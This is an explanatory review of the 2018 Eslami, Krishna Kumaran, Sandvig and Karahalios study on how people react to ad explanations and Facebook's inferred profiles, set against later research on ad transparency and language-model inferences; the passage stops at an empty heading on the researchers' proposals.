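# Explaining targeted ads to users: the 2018 study by Eslami, Krishna Kumaran, Sandvig and Karahalios

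## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

Online behavioral advertising is the practice of choosing ads for a person based on records of what that person does online. In contextual advertising, by contrast, an ad network matches the ad to the page, so every reader of a gardening article may get the same ad for spades. Companies that use behavioral advertising usually hide the process from users, though some show them part of it.

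In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues studied how people respond when they learn how ads are targeted to them. They showed 32 people why they were getting particular ads, what Facebook had inferred about them, and how advertisers use those inferences. They presented the results in April 2018 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants preferred specific explanations as long as these did not feel creepy, and many came to think less of advertising algorithms.

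### How an ad reaches a person

Suppose a woman in Denver reads reviews of mountain bikes and follows a cycling club on Facebook. Facebook's software then adds "mountain biking" to her inferred profile, a list of her interests and traits. A local bike shop chooses to show its ad on Facebook to people aged 25 to 45 who live near Denver and are interested in mountain biking. Each of these criteria is a targeting attribute. The woman meets all of them, so the ad can appear in her feed. A link on the ad, worded something like "Why am I seeing this ad?", opens an ad explanation, a short text that gives her age range, location and interest as the reasons.

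Inferred profiles can draw on more kinds of data than this example suggests. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, reported that Facebook's profiles in 2018 drew on what users posted, liked, shared and commented on, and on their visits to outside websites that had installed the "Facebook pixel", a tool that sends visitors' activity back to the company. Other firms, called data aggregators, combine online activity with shop purchases and public records such as voter registrations, then sell the resulting profiles.

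Much of this has changed since the study. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of Facebook's ad controls, reports that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature dates from 2014 and that a 2023 update added a section on the user's past activity. Advertisers now have fewer interests to choose from because Facebook's parent company, Meta, has merged some of them into broader groups, a change that took full effect in January 2026 (Meta, *Version 24.0*). Meta can also show an ad to people outside some of the advertiser's selections when that brings cheaper results, but this doesn't apply to location, age, gender or exclusions (Meta, *Advantage Targeting*). Under Meta's Advantage+ automation, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and the ad material, and Meta's software chooses who sees the ad (Rijo, *Explaining Advantage+*, 2026). The bike shop in the example makes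 its selections by hand, which was the arrangement the study's participants saw.

### What researchers knew by 2018

Users understood little of this. For *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012), Ur, Leon and colleagues interviewed 48 people without a computing background in Pittsburgh in August 2011. Most realized that companies tailor ads somehow, but only 14 mentioned browsing history as a basis, and some of them thought its use was hypothetical. ("I'd hope they weren't doing that," one woman said.) Other mistakes exaggerated the tracking. More than half (26) believed that cookies, the small browser files that ad companies use for tracking, could collect their name and address. The advertising industry had tried to inform people by putting an icon on behavioral ads that linked to a notice. When the interviewers showed two versions of this icon on paper, 41 people had never seen either, and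 ten thought it invited companies to buy the ad space.

Five years later, Yaxing Yao and Yang Wang of Syracuse University found much the same thing. Two-thirds of their interviewees did not realize that outside ad networks track people from site to site, as Ross reported in *Consumers Have Poor Understanding of Tracking Methods Used by Online Advertisers* (2017).

Telling people more about online tracking and profiling tended to worry them. In *Watching Them Watching Me*, Schaub, Marella and colleagues (2016) had 24 people browse the web before and after installing a privacy extension. Those who got a real extension, which listed the companies tracking them, grew more concerned as they saw how common tracking was, although feeling protected by the extension offset some of this concern. In *What do they know about me?*, Rao, Schaub and Sadeh (2015) asked eight people to look up their own behavioral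 profiles, then surveyed 100 people online. More than 70% of participants voiced concerns, for instance about the collection of credit and health data.

Eslami and colleagues argued that disclosures like these had all come from third parties, and that nobody therefore knew how people would respond if advertisers disclosed this information themselves. This is a fair description of the browser extensions, but it fits Rao and colleagues' study less well, since its participants read pages that Google, Yahoo and the data firm BlueKai had themselves put up for users.

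Another reason for caution came from outside advertising. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec described an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to three levels of transparency. Some saw only their final grade. Others also got a paragraph explaining the adjustment, and the rest got that paragraph plus the raw grades from their peers and the change made to each. All of them then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as having received less than they expected if their final grade was more than two points below the grade they had given their own essay.

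| What the student saw | Mean trust, grade lower than expected | Mean trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and how the adjustment works | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, how the adjustment works, and the raw peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In Kizilcec's experiment, explaining the grading procedure closed the gap in trust between students who had done worse than they expected and the rest, but adding the raw grades reopened it. So both too little and too much transparency eroded trust, but only among these students. Averaged over everyone, transparency had no significant effect. Eslami and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that high transparency did as much harm as low, without mentioning that this applied only to disappointed students. This limit matters for advertising, where the closest equivalent to a disappointing grade is perhaps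 an inferred interest that strikes a person as wrong or insulting. Kizilcec didn't test anything like that, so the experiment is good evidence that more explanation can backfire but only weak evidence of how much explanation an ad should include.

### The authors and their questions

Motahhare Eslami, Sneha Krishna Kumaran and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign wrote the paper with Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan. Eslami and Karahalios were also affiliated with Adobe Research. Eslami, Karahalios and Sandvig had earlier studied how Facebook users think about the algorithm that selects posts for their feeds. The US National Science Foundation and Google helped fund the work. Google sells behavioral advertising and provides its own ad explanations, though the inferred profiles that participants examined were Facebook's.

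The researchers asked two questions. The first was how users judge existing ad explanations, and how these compare with the explanations users would write for themselves. The second was what users think when they see information a platform normally hides, namely the attributes its algorithm has derived about them and how advertisers use those attributes.

### What happened in a session

Each session was an interview that included tasks and lasted between an hour and a half and three hours. The interviewer began by asking whether the participant found online ads useful, explained behavioral advertising to anyone who had not heard of it, and checked whether the participant had seen ad explanations before.

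Participants then opened websites they chose on their own laptop, tablet or phone, so they saw ads that real systems had picked for them. For each ad, they said whether it looked generic or personalized and, if personalized, why they thought they were getting it. Then they read the ad's explanation, if it had one, and judged how well it accounted for the ad. They continued until they had seen explanations from at least five advertisers, and they compared those explanations.

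For the first writing task, participants then picked another ad that interested them, guessed without looking at its explanation why they had been shown it, and wrote the explanation they would have liked to get. To stop them from copying what they had just read, the researchers gave them three unusual examples based on press reports. One was vague, one mentioned something the user had never been asked to disclose, and one described a feature of the user's social network. In pilot sessions, participants did this task before seeing any real explanations, but the researchers moved it because many people had never seen an ad explanation and had trouble writing one.

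The interviewer then used their own account to demonstrate Facebook's ad preferences page (the "Algorithm View" in the paper), which shows the profile Facebook has inferred about a user. Participants explored their own page and discussed how well its contents matched their sense of who they were. They talked only about attributes they felt comfortable sharing. The interviewers never used the word "algorithm" during the study.

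Participants then acted as advertisers. They named a product they might soon buy and used Facebook's Advertiser View, the screen on which advertisers build an audience, to target people like themselves. Many noticed that the targeting options included attributes from their own inferred profiles.

In the second writing task, participants wrote as the advertiser and explained this new ad to the audience they had just defined. The interviewer then told them that the ad would appear in their own News Feed, because they belonged to that audience, and asked them to judge and revise the explanation as a user.

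Someone may leave a detail out of an explanation because they don't want to read it or because they don't know whether it is true. The two tasks help distinguish these reasons. In the first, participants could only guess at the advertiser's reasons. In the second, they knew the exact targeting factors because they had chosen them, so an omission suggests they would rather not be told that detail. This reasoning depends on the advertiser knowing what the audience is. An advertiser who leaves that choice to Advantage+ today has no such list of factors to disclose or withhold.

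### Who took part

The researchers advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site, for people in and around San Francisco who had a Facebook account and could bring their own device. They wanted to avoid the computing students and professionals who often fill such studies. They used quotas to choose 32 people from 207 replies, aiming to match the US population on gender, age, education, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. They paid each participant $60.

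The 32 participants included a hair stylist, a driver and a mechanic, and half were women. But the sample matched the country only roughly. One participant was 55 or older, one had stopped at a high school diploma, and two were Hispanic, all far below those groups' shares of American adults. More than half had at least a bachelor's degree.

One researcher coded the interview transcripts line by line, labeling each passage and grouping the labels into broader themes. Three researchers met to discuss and revise the themes until they agreed. This is ordinary practice for qualitative work, but the paper gives no figure for how consistently separate coders would have labeled the same passage. Schaub and colleagues did report one for their interviews.

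Five of the 32 participants knew that ad explanations existed. The others had never seen one or vaguely remembered an icon they had not clicked. Eight were surprised during the session that advertisers would reveal such information at all; one said, "it's weird because I didn't even know it was there." None had seen their inferred profile.

A larger survey a few months after the paper came out suggests that this last result was close to typical. In September 2018, Hitlin and Rainie directed a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to their ad preferences pages. 74% had not known that the list of their traits and interests existed, and only 12% had known, so a sample of 32 could easily include few or none of the informed users.

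### What the design can and cannot show

The study is good at bringing out the range of things people might say, because participants looked at their own ads and profiles, had time to think aloud, and answered an interviewer's follow-up questions. It provides much weaker evidence about causes. It had no control group, so we can't tell how opinions would have shifted in people who spent two hours talking about advertising without seeing a profile. Schaub and colleagues had addressed this problem by giving some participants a placebo extension that claimed to protect privacy but did nothing, and by varying the order in which people visited websites.

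All participants in the 2018 study went through the views in the same order. By the second writing task, they had read several real explanations, written one, examined their profile and built an audience. They had also switched to a different product and to the advertiser's role. Any of these, or tiredness, could account for a difference between the two texts. The examples handed out before the first task were meant to widen participants' ideas, but one mentioned something the user had never been asked to disclose, which may have made participants think of intrusive explanations. Participants also chose which inferred attributes to discuss, so the most sensitive ones may never have come up.

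The evidence is also mostly about attitudes. A participant's statement that they would buy from a candid advertiser does not show that they would actually do so. The researchers did not contact participants again, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether changes of mind during the session lasted or affected behavior. In a later field study, *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues followed people for four weeks rather than a single session.

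For most of its themes, the paper reports how many participants raised the theme in a loosely structured conversation. These counts do not estimate how common a view is among Facebook users, and they may not even show how common it was among the participants. For example, eight participants said they were surprised that advertisers explain themselves, but not all of the other 24 said they had expected it.

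## What did people want an ad explanation to say, and in how much detail?

When participants in the 2018 study judged ad explanations, they wanted an explanation to help them understand why they had got that particular ad (interpretability) and to connect the ad with who they were. They did not want it to be creepy. Eslami and colleagues saw the same preferences in the explanations that participants wrote themselves.

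### Detail about this ad

Most of the explanations participants found on their own screens were not interpretable. One typical explanation attributed an ad to interests inferred from the user's browsing, without naming an interest or a page. Vague explanations like this confused 20 of the 32 participants. One man objected that it "doesn't tell you why it's that specific ad."

Longer texts could be just as confusing. One listed search history, cookies and other devices as sources of data, but participants still couldn't tell which of their searches had led to the ad. They disliked general accounts of targeting even when they learned something new from them. Six people suspected advertisers of being vague on purpose and trusted them less as a result.

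By contrast, 22 participants preferred explanations that named the data or the inference behind the ad. One such explanation cited the user's visit to a particular website, her age range and her location. Details specific to the ad helped, and more detail about targeting in general was no substitute.

The researchers also checked how specific an explanation needed to be. One explanation attributed an ad to the user's interest in personal finance, her age range and her location, but left out the pages she had liked and the ads she had clicked. When the interviewer asked participants whether they would like those details too, they said they had enough detail. The researchers described this explanation as giving "factors but not their values", though more exactly, it gave the inference without the evidence for it. The paper doesn't report how many people the interviewer asked.

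A larger experiment suggests that many people do want some of that evidence. In *What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020), 231 Twitter users in the United States and Britain downloaded Twitter's records of the ads they had seen in the previous 90 days and the criteria advertisers had used to target them. The researchers showed each person up to six of their most heavily targeted ads, each with a different style of explanation. For the 193 people who saw all six styles, the table gives the share who agreed with three statements about each style. Dashes mark results that the paper gives only as a chart.

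| Explanation | Contents | Useful | Want one like it for all Twitter ads | More concerned about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No targeting information | 31.3% | – | 28.2% |
| Facebook's | A list uploaded by the advertiser, age, location | 41.4% | – | – |
| Twitter's | Usually an interest and a location | 48.8% | 39.8% | 34.8% |
| Detailed Text | Every type of targeting used | 63.6% | 54.9% | – |
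| Detailed Visual | Every type, marked as used or not used | 71.2% | 64.4% | – |
| "Creepy" | Every type, plus the user's device, browser and internet address | 78.6% | 68.8% | 77.2% |

The Twitter users found the three detailed versions more useful than the platforms' own explanations. When they described their ideal explanation, 46.8% asked for the specific actions or demographic traits behind the ad, such as what they had tweeted or clicked on. That is more detail than the 2018 participants thought they needed, but the Twitter users had just compared several explanations and seen what each left out, while the 2018 participants were commenting on a text they already liked.

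The six versions differed in layout and wording as well as in detail. The "creepy" one, for instance, used "you are" where others used "you may". We therefore can't tell how much of its high rating came from the extra facts. Those facts didn't make it seem more complete either, since 53.0% thought nothing was missing from it, compared with 61.2% for the Detailed Visual version.

Platforms now differ widely in how specific their ad explanations are. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed explanations collected from users in Germany up to March 2025. Facebook's and Instagram's were highly detailed, but YouTube's were largely generic, so the 2018 participants' main complaint still applied to YouTube.

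### What made explanations creepy

Seven of the 2018 participants found vague explanations creepy, and four felt the same about explanations that pointed to the exact products they had looked at. Vague explanations left people free to imagine the worst, and one woman was sure that advertisers had been reading her email and were afraid to admit it. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2017), a review of research up to September 2016, describes an earlier experiment in which highly personalized ads made people feel more vulnerable when firms had not been open about using their data, but not when they had been.

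Specific explanations caused alarm for other reasons. One participant learned that she was seeing an ad because close friends had birthdays in the next seven to 30 days, and she wondered how anyone could know that. Another concluded that Amazon had sold their information to Facebook. An advertiser therefore can't count on a vaguer explanation being less creepy.

When participants wrote their own explanations, six left out details to avoid being creepy. One had owned five generations of Samsung's Galaxy phone and guessed that this was why he was seeing an ad for the next one. His explanation mentioned loyalty to the brand and many earlier purchases, but no models or dates. He said that a text reminding him of the day he bought a phone would scare him.

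Acting as an advertiser, participant P5 targeted people who, like him, were young, liked music, had an income in a certain range and rented their homes. He then wrote an explanation that mentioned only youth and music. He left out income and renting because he did not want an advertiser to "tell it back to me." He had chosen both attributes himself, so he can't have omitted them for fear of a mistake.

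The Samsung owner made a fact vaguer, but P5 removed two facts altogether. He seems to have objected to their subject, and a vaguer reference to his finances might have bothered him just as much. Precision can't have been the problem, since an income range is no more exact than an age range. Anyone who read his explanation would think that only age and music mattered, when half of the targeting concerned money and housing.

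People made similar choices in a larger study, *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Zilbershtein, Barile and colleagues, 2024), in which 864 participants wrote, revised or rated ad explanations for hypothetical viewers of a video service. The writers could choose from nine facts about the viewer, including age group, gender, favorite genres and hours watched, but used about two on average. Some did not want age and gender mentioned even if advertisers had used them. People assigned to write as advertisers chose much the same facts as those writing as viewers, which makes it less of a concern that P5 wrote his explanation in the advertiser's role in the 2018 study. But none of the participants were reading about themselves, and they saw no actual ad.

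Wei and colleagues' "creepy" explanation raised privacy concerns in 77.2% of people, yet 68.8% wanted one like it for every ad. At least 46% of people must therefore have both felt more concerned and wanted such explanations, so an explanation can evidently disturb people without making them wish they had not seen it. Following the 2018 paper's advice to keep explanations "non-creepy" would suit P5, but it would withhold information that many others want.

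More detail did little to increase trust, however. Only a minority of the Twitter users trusted the advertiser more after reading any of the six versions, and only the Detailed Visual version increased trust significantly more than Twitter's own explanation. This gives some reason to doubt the 2018 participants' claim that they would trust candid advertisers more.

### Where the data came from

People's reactions also depend on how a company got its information. Kim, Barasz and John, in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), first asked 149 people to rate from 1 to 7 whether Facebook should use each of 30 targeting practices. Ratings averaged 4.58 for using activity on the site that shows the ad, but 3.05 for activity on other sites. People also preferred ads based on what they had stated about themselves (4.08) to ads based on what the company had inferred (3.11).

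The researchers then tested whether revealing these practices changed people's interest in what the ad was selling. In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films, either within the survey or on a separate website, and then saw an ad for a fictitious online bookstore. Some saw only the ad, while others also saw a sentence beside it saying that the ad was based on their clicks. Interest in the store averaged 3.87 out of 7 with no message, 3.56 when the message referred to clicks within the survey, and 2.83 when it referred to clicks on a third-party site. Only the third-party message lowered interest significantly compared with no message, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

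A second experiment, with 348 people and an ad for an online art gallery, compared stated with inferred information. Interest averaged 2.96 with no message, 3.10 with a message attributing the ad to information people had stated, and 2.52 with one attributing it to information the researchers had inferred. The drop for inferred information was 0.3 standard deviations, about half the drop for third-party clicks.

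People learned from these messages that somebody had inferred something about them, but not what. The experiments therefore show that the source of the data can put people off even when the level of detail stays the same, which fits the 2018 participant's alarm about Amazon. The results seem to conflict with the warm response to the explanation that cited an inferred interest in personal finance. But Kim and colleagues measured interest in a product, while the 2018 interviews were about satisfaction with an explanation. Someone could appreciate being told about an inference and still lose interest in the product.

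Disclosure sometimes helped the advertiser. Kim and colleagues ran two field experiments on websites where members of loyalty programs spend their points:

- On one site, with 9,079 users, they changed the heading above some suggested products from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The average click rate rose from 0.09 to 0.10, and spending on those products rose too.
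- On the other, with 1,862 users, the new heading was "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". The click rate rose from 0.08 to 0.12, but revenue did not change significantly.

The researchers attribute the gains to trust, since members tend to trust companies whose loyalty programs they join. In a separate study of Facebook users, they found that people were more interested in ads whose explanations revealed more acceptable practices, but only if they trusted Facebook at least moderately. But the researchers did not vary trust in the field experiments, so something else about these sites could explain the gains. Both headings also disclosed practices that people already accept, and both were visible without a click, whereas Facebook users have to click to read an explanation.

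More recent evidence from chatbots also suggests that disclosure can have drawbacks. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarizes research by Tang and colleagues, who found that people often failed to notice personalized ads inside a chatbot's answers. When a disclosure pointed the ads out, people trusted the chatbot less and found the ads more intrusive. Such a disclosure is more basic than an ad explanation, because it tells people that they are seeing an ad at all.

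### A link to the reader's identity

The most common complaint in 2018 was about the third criterion. Twenty-four participants disliked explanations that did not feel personal enough, and 17 wanted their own explanations to address them as individuals. A specific reason was not enough. One woman rejected the idea that she might get an ad because a friend was shopping for a Chanel bag, since that reason, though clear, is about the friend.

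Participants liked to see traits they were proud of. One woman had targeted both "people between ages 20-30" and "millennials", but she put only "millennials" in her explanation because she took some pride in the word. A mountain biker wrote, "Because you like the same cool things we do (bikes, beer, coffee, Santa Cruz)". Both explanations used personal facts, as the creepy ones did, but the writers were happy to see these facts repeated.

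This finding has been tested less than the other two. The closest test is by Wei and colleagues, who asked people about particular attributes that advertisers had used to target them. People who found an attribute accurate were much more likely to want ads based on it (a correlation of 0.73). But that result is about which ads people want, and none of these experiments compared a flattering explanation with a neutral one for the same ad. Following the participants' preference would also give advertisers a reason to mention the most flattering attribute rather than the one that mattered most.

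### Who wanted explanations, and when

At the start of the session, eight participants said they rarely found online ads useful, 19 said sometimes and five said often. According to Eslami and colleagues, explanations appealed mainly to the 19 who sometimes found ads useful. The other two groups cared little about explanations, because people who often found ads useful would look at an interesting product regardless of why they were shown the ad, and people who rarely did would ignore the ad anyway.

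The researchers also separated nine participants who worried about advertisers using their data from 23 who did not. They write that explanations mattered most to people who disliked advertising, mainly because of privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who rarely found ads useful didn't care. Both could be true if some people dislike ads for being irrelevant and others for being intrusive, but the paper does not report how much the two groups overlapped.

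It can be hard to tell whether someone cares about ad explanations. P5 couldn't think of a reason why an explanation would make him feel better about an ad. But when he compared real explanations, he said he was more comfortable with the specific ones because he understood them better.

Lee and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by asking people about individual ads soon after they saw them. Sixty people installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Up to six times a day, they answered questions about one of these ads, including whether they wanted to know more about why it was targeted at them. They said yes for 1,281 of 4,251 ads, or 30%.

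People's reaction to an ad best predicted whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of unexpectedness multiplied the odds of wanting one by about 3.3, and each extra point of creepiness by about 1.6. People with more general privacy concern were less likely to want explanations, although this result was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for their reactions to each ad. This counts against the 2018 paper's claim about privacy. Lee and colleagues suggest that concerned people may already know more about targeting. Another reason may be that some people felt powerless (one interviewee said "they're gonna do it anyways") and saw no use in an explanation.

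Many of the 36 participants who were interviewed said they wanted an explanation to check a suspicion. One man had talked about tacos but never looked them up on his computer, and he wanted to know how an ad for them had ended up there. Others wondered whether companies were tracking them across devices or selling their data to one another. An explanation listing age, location and an interest in food would be specific, but the man still would not know whether anyone had listened to him. Similarly, 34.2% of participants in a study by Wei and colleagues wanted to know more about how the advertiser had obtained their information.

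The 30% figure doesn't measure how often people would open an explanation on their own. Lee and colleagues paid participants for each set of answers and presented every ad as targeted, though some probably were not. Looking for an explanation also takes effort. In a recent study described by the University of Chicago, Kevin Bryson and colleagues asked 200 people to use the ad transparency tools of eight apps. Many could not find the tools' main page, and participants had hundreds of questions that the tools could not answer.

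Even an explanation that directly addressed a suspicion might not remove it. In *More Than Just Data* (2025), Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues surveyed 35 people about the belief that companies listen to conversations to target ads. Of the respondents, 63% believed this, and technical and legal clarifications had only a limited effect.

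## What happened when people saw what Facebook had inferred about them?

After the first writing task, participants in the 2018 study opened their ad preferences pages and read what Facebook had inferred about them. Many were eager to look, and one said they would pay to see such a profile. By the end, 26 of the 32 had concluded that advertising algorithms were less perceptive and powerful than they had thought. Eslami and colleagues call this "algorithm disillusionment" and welcome it, because they think people who have seen an algorithm's limits fear it less and understand it better.

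### How participants lost faith in the algorithm

Before they saw their profiles, 12 participants spoke as if advertising algorithms knew them well. "Their robots know me," said participant P9. The researchers call this belief algorithmic authority. Users who hold it think an algorithm is perceptive and powerful, so they assume it is probably right.

Twenty-three participants at first tried to justify interests that didn't fit them. P8 had no idea why Facebook thought he was interested in Minneapolis, then suggested it was because he liked the musician Prince, who had lived in that area. Another man guessed that Facebook had listed "Whole Foods" because he shopped at Amazon, which had just bought the grocery chain. Fourteen people couldn't think of a concrete reason but assumed they must have done something to prompt the interest. A few searched their likes and groups for the cause.

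Seven participants blamed themselves for giving Facebook poor data. P11 had "unliked" every page on Facebook and thought this was why his profile listed so few interests. P8 noticed that an important interest of his was missing and decided to follow more pages about it, saying, "I gotta help [Facebook] out."

Participants found the mistakes harder to excuse as they saw more of them. Some profiles included "tears", "Wednesdays" or "toxicity". Twelve participants were disappointed that obvious interests were missing. P9, for example, took photography classes and posted many photos on Facebook, but photography wasn't on the list. Sixteen worked out how particular errors might have happened. P12 was puzzled by "kayaking" until they remembered having the app for Kayak, a travel comparison site. By this point P9 had changed their mind about the robots: "maybe you are not as smart as I thought you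 were."

P8 and P12 each found a plausible cause for an odd interest, but neither could check whether it was the real one. Yet the paper presents the Prince story as a sign of deference to the algorithm and the Kayak story as a diagnosis of its weaknesses. Some of the 23 participants who justified errors may have just been curious about what caused the errors.

Eslami and colleagues argue that people make more excuses for an algorithm if they believe it can't be wrong, and they cite an experiment by Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*. Twelve people wrote about recent emotional events while an on-screen meter, which actually moved at random, appeared to rate how positive their writing was. Their median rating of the meter was still "slightly accurate", and one person excused its mistakes by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with." But Springer and colleagues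 told everyone that an intelligent algorithm was reading their text, so they had no comparison group without that expectation. The experiment shows that people will excuse a useless algorithm, but not that they do so because they believe in it, since people also tend to see patterns in random events.

People kept trusting the mood meter but lost trust in the profiles Facebook had inferred about them. One likely reason is that moods are vague and people can be unsure of their own, but they know whether they go kayaking.

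It is also somewhat unclear how far opinions fell. Only 12 participants voiced a belief in algorithmic authority before seeing their profiles, so at least 14 of the 26 who became disillusioned had not voiced one. They may have held the belief without mentioning it, but the researchers did not ask participants to rate the algorithm before and after.

Larger surveys suggest that most people find their profiles fairly accurate. In Hitlin and Rainie's 2018 survey, 59% of American Facebook users said their list of categories was accurate and 27% said it was not. But only 13% called it "very" accurate, and someone can think a list is roughly right while rejecting many of its entries. In a 2019 study of profiles from Google, Facebook and two data firms, participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests listed for them (reported in Farke and Golla, 2023, *How Does Connecting Online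 Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*). Participants in the study by Eslami and her colleagues discussed individual entries with an interviewer, which probably made them notice more errors than people who only rated the whole list.

### Flattering and unflattering mistakes

People did not mind every mistake. One 30-year-old woman was happy that Facebook had labeled her a "baby boomer" and suggested that she came across as business-oriented and mature, unlike someone who looks at ads for Botox. Another participant, P16, was angry that Facebook had called him a "late technology adopter". He considered himself an early adopter and listed his game systems, smart TV and new phones as proof. Ten participants were also very pleased when Facebook correctly identified something they were proud of, such as being a frequent traveler. The same wish for a flattering link to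 their identity had shaped the ad explanations they wrote.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, found similar reactions in a much larger group. They asked 465 Americans to give an app access to their contacts, calendar, location and at least ten photos. Language models then inferred five things about each person. One participant did not mind an error about their career, because it made them seem "more prestigious" than they were. Another was glad the models had overestimated their income. But a third, who described themselves as "so broke", worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe such an overestimate.

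People may happily accept errors that flatter them, so mistakes in a profile don't always disillusion them. A user's satisfaction with a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Does seeing an algorithm's limits reduce fear?

Eslami and colleagues argue that people fear algorithms partly because they overestimate them and can't see how they work. They cite a Facebook user who was scared when the site recommended a great-aunt she had never known about. Seeing algorithms make mistakes often eased participants' fear, they write, and made them feel more secure. They therefore want platforms to make inferred profiles easier to find, perhaps by occasionally showing them in users' feeds.

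The paper doesn't report how many participants' fear subsided, and it quotes nobody saying theirs did. Many participants laughed at the errors, which could be a sign of relief or just amusement.

Farke and Golla ran a better test with 170 Google users in May 2022. Participants first looked at up to nine of their own past searches, videos and map activities and guessed which advertising interests Google would infer from them. This had no significant effect on their concern about Google's data collection. The 133 participants who had personalized ads turned on then saw the interests Google had actually assigned to them. Of these, 46 became less concerned and 12 became more concerned.

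Some of their reasons support the 2018 argument. Twenty-one people were less concerned because the interests were inaccurate, and one said "a lot is so wrong it doesn't matter." Others thought the interests were too generic to reveal anything personal, or saw little risk in Google knowing them. However, part of the drop could be due to a change in the question. The earlier questions were about how much information Google collects, while the last was about Google learning these interests.

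Farke and Golla also doubt that people were right to feel reassured. Google had assigned the median participant 180 interests, and almost half of the participants rated theirs as moderately or extremely accurate. An interest in clothes reveals little, but a long list of such interests can describe one person in detail and even identify them. The researchers call this the "generic paradox", because people judge each interest separately and overlook what the whole list reveals. Google replaced the page in November 2022 with My Ad Center, which lists fewer interests and gives users more control over ad topics.

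Other evidence suggests that errors make people less comfortable. In Hitlin and Rainie's survey, 78% of people who found their list inaccurate were uncomfortable with Facebook making it, compared with 48% of those who found it accurate. Participants in Radway and colleagues' study were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. These are correlations, and people who dislike profiling may be quicker to find fault with a profile. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that mistakes generally put people at ease. Perhaps people see a wrong label as less of a privacy breach but are more bothered by how it describes them.

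Even when users become less afraid, their new view may not be more realistic. Hitlin and Rainie describe Facebook's page as at least a partial compilation of how the company classifies users, and an audit has since found it incomplete. A user who sees a poor list can't tell whether the information behind it is equally poor. Advertisers may not need accurate labels either, because, as Hitlin and Rainie point out, someone who would never call themselves a liberal may still behave online like people who do. Since advertisers can now let Meta's software choose the audience, a list of interests is an even weaker guide to how well Meta targets its ads.

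Algorithmic authority has two parts, perceptiveness and power over people. The kayaking error is a good reason to think an algorithm is less perceptive, but it doesn't show that advertising has little power. In *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising*, Lam (2023) summarizes a study in which she and her colleagues found that targeting is effective, though probably because people see the ads repeatedly. If so, an algorithm could misunderstand someone and still influence what they buy.

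### Would more accurate inferences restore the algorithm's authority?

Participants in the 2018 study became disillusioned because they saw the algorithm's errors, so a better algorithm might have the opposite effect. Researchers have since used language models to show people more detailed inferences about themselves. Those inferences come from research prototypes, so they indicate what a company could infer but not what any advertising platform currently does.

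*Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) turned 14 people's YouTube histories into interactive maps. A language model sorted the 20,000 to 40,000 videos in each history into topics and summarized them. Nine participants found the results accurate, and five asked why they were so accurate. Many were surprised by how much they had watched, or by how little of it matched their goals. One man spoke of "the gap between my perception and my actual self", as if the map showed who he really was. These reactions are closer to algorithmic authority than to disillusionment. However, the participants were all young graduates. They could also see the videos behind each topic, so some may have been responding to their own records as much as to the inferences.

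In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues used a language model to draw inferences, including ones about personality and relationships, from the past conversations of 18 regular ChatGPT users. Participants rated 77.2% of 215 inferences as accurate and were generally more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, told that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not expected the system to work this out from her conversations. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.82 for inferences that were neither.

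Errors still put people off. The woman who said "it knows" also wanted to tell the system it was wrong when it treated a single request as a habit. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a study of what AI models infer from people's social media videos, found that some users wanted to correct mistakes while others ignored them, but that mistakes made the system seem "broken". Errors remain common in some settings. Participants in a study by Radway and colleagues rated 48.8% of inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Radway and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and limited the analysis to about three minutes per person, so they expect a large company could do better.

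More accurate inferences would therefore probably cause less disillusionment and strengthen many people's belief in algorithmic authority. But none of these newer studies measured that belief directly, and their accuracy figures depend on users' own judgments. Someone who already trusts an algorithm may rate it too generously, as people did with the random mood meter. This is a bigger problem for inferences about personality or loneliness, which are harder to check than an interest in kayaking. People might then trust an algorithm's wrong inferences because it was right about their hobbies.

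Greater accuracy may not make people feel safer either. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using inferences to improve later conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with advertisers using them to target ads (2.58). In Radway and colleagues' study, people became less willing to give apps access to their data after seeing what the models had inferred. Willingness fell most among those who found the inferences accurate and were uncomfortable with them. About half (52%) said they would change how they grant permissions, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

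## Can an explanation satisfy users and still mislead them, and what should platforms do?

Participants in the 2018 study knew little about ad explanations and inferred profiles, so Eslami and colleagues mainly advised platforms to make both more visible. They also warned that a false explanation may still satisfy people. An audit published two months before their paper had found that Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

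### What the researchers proposed

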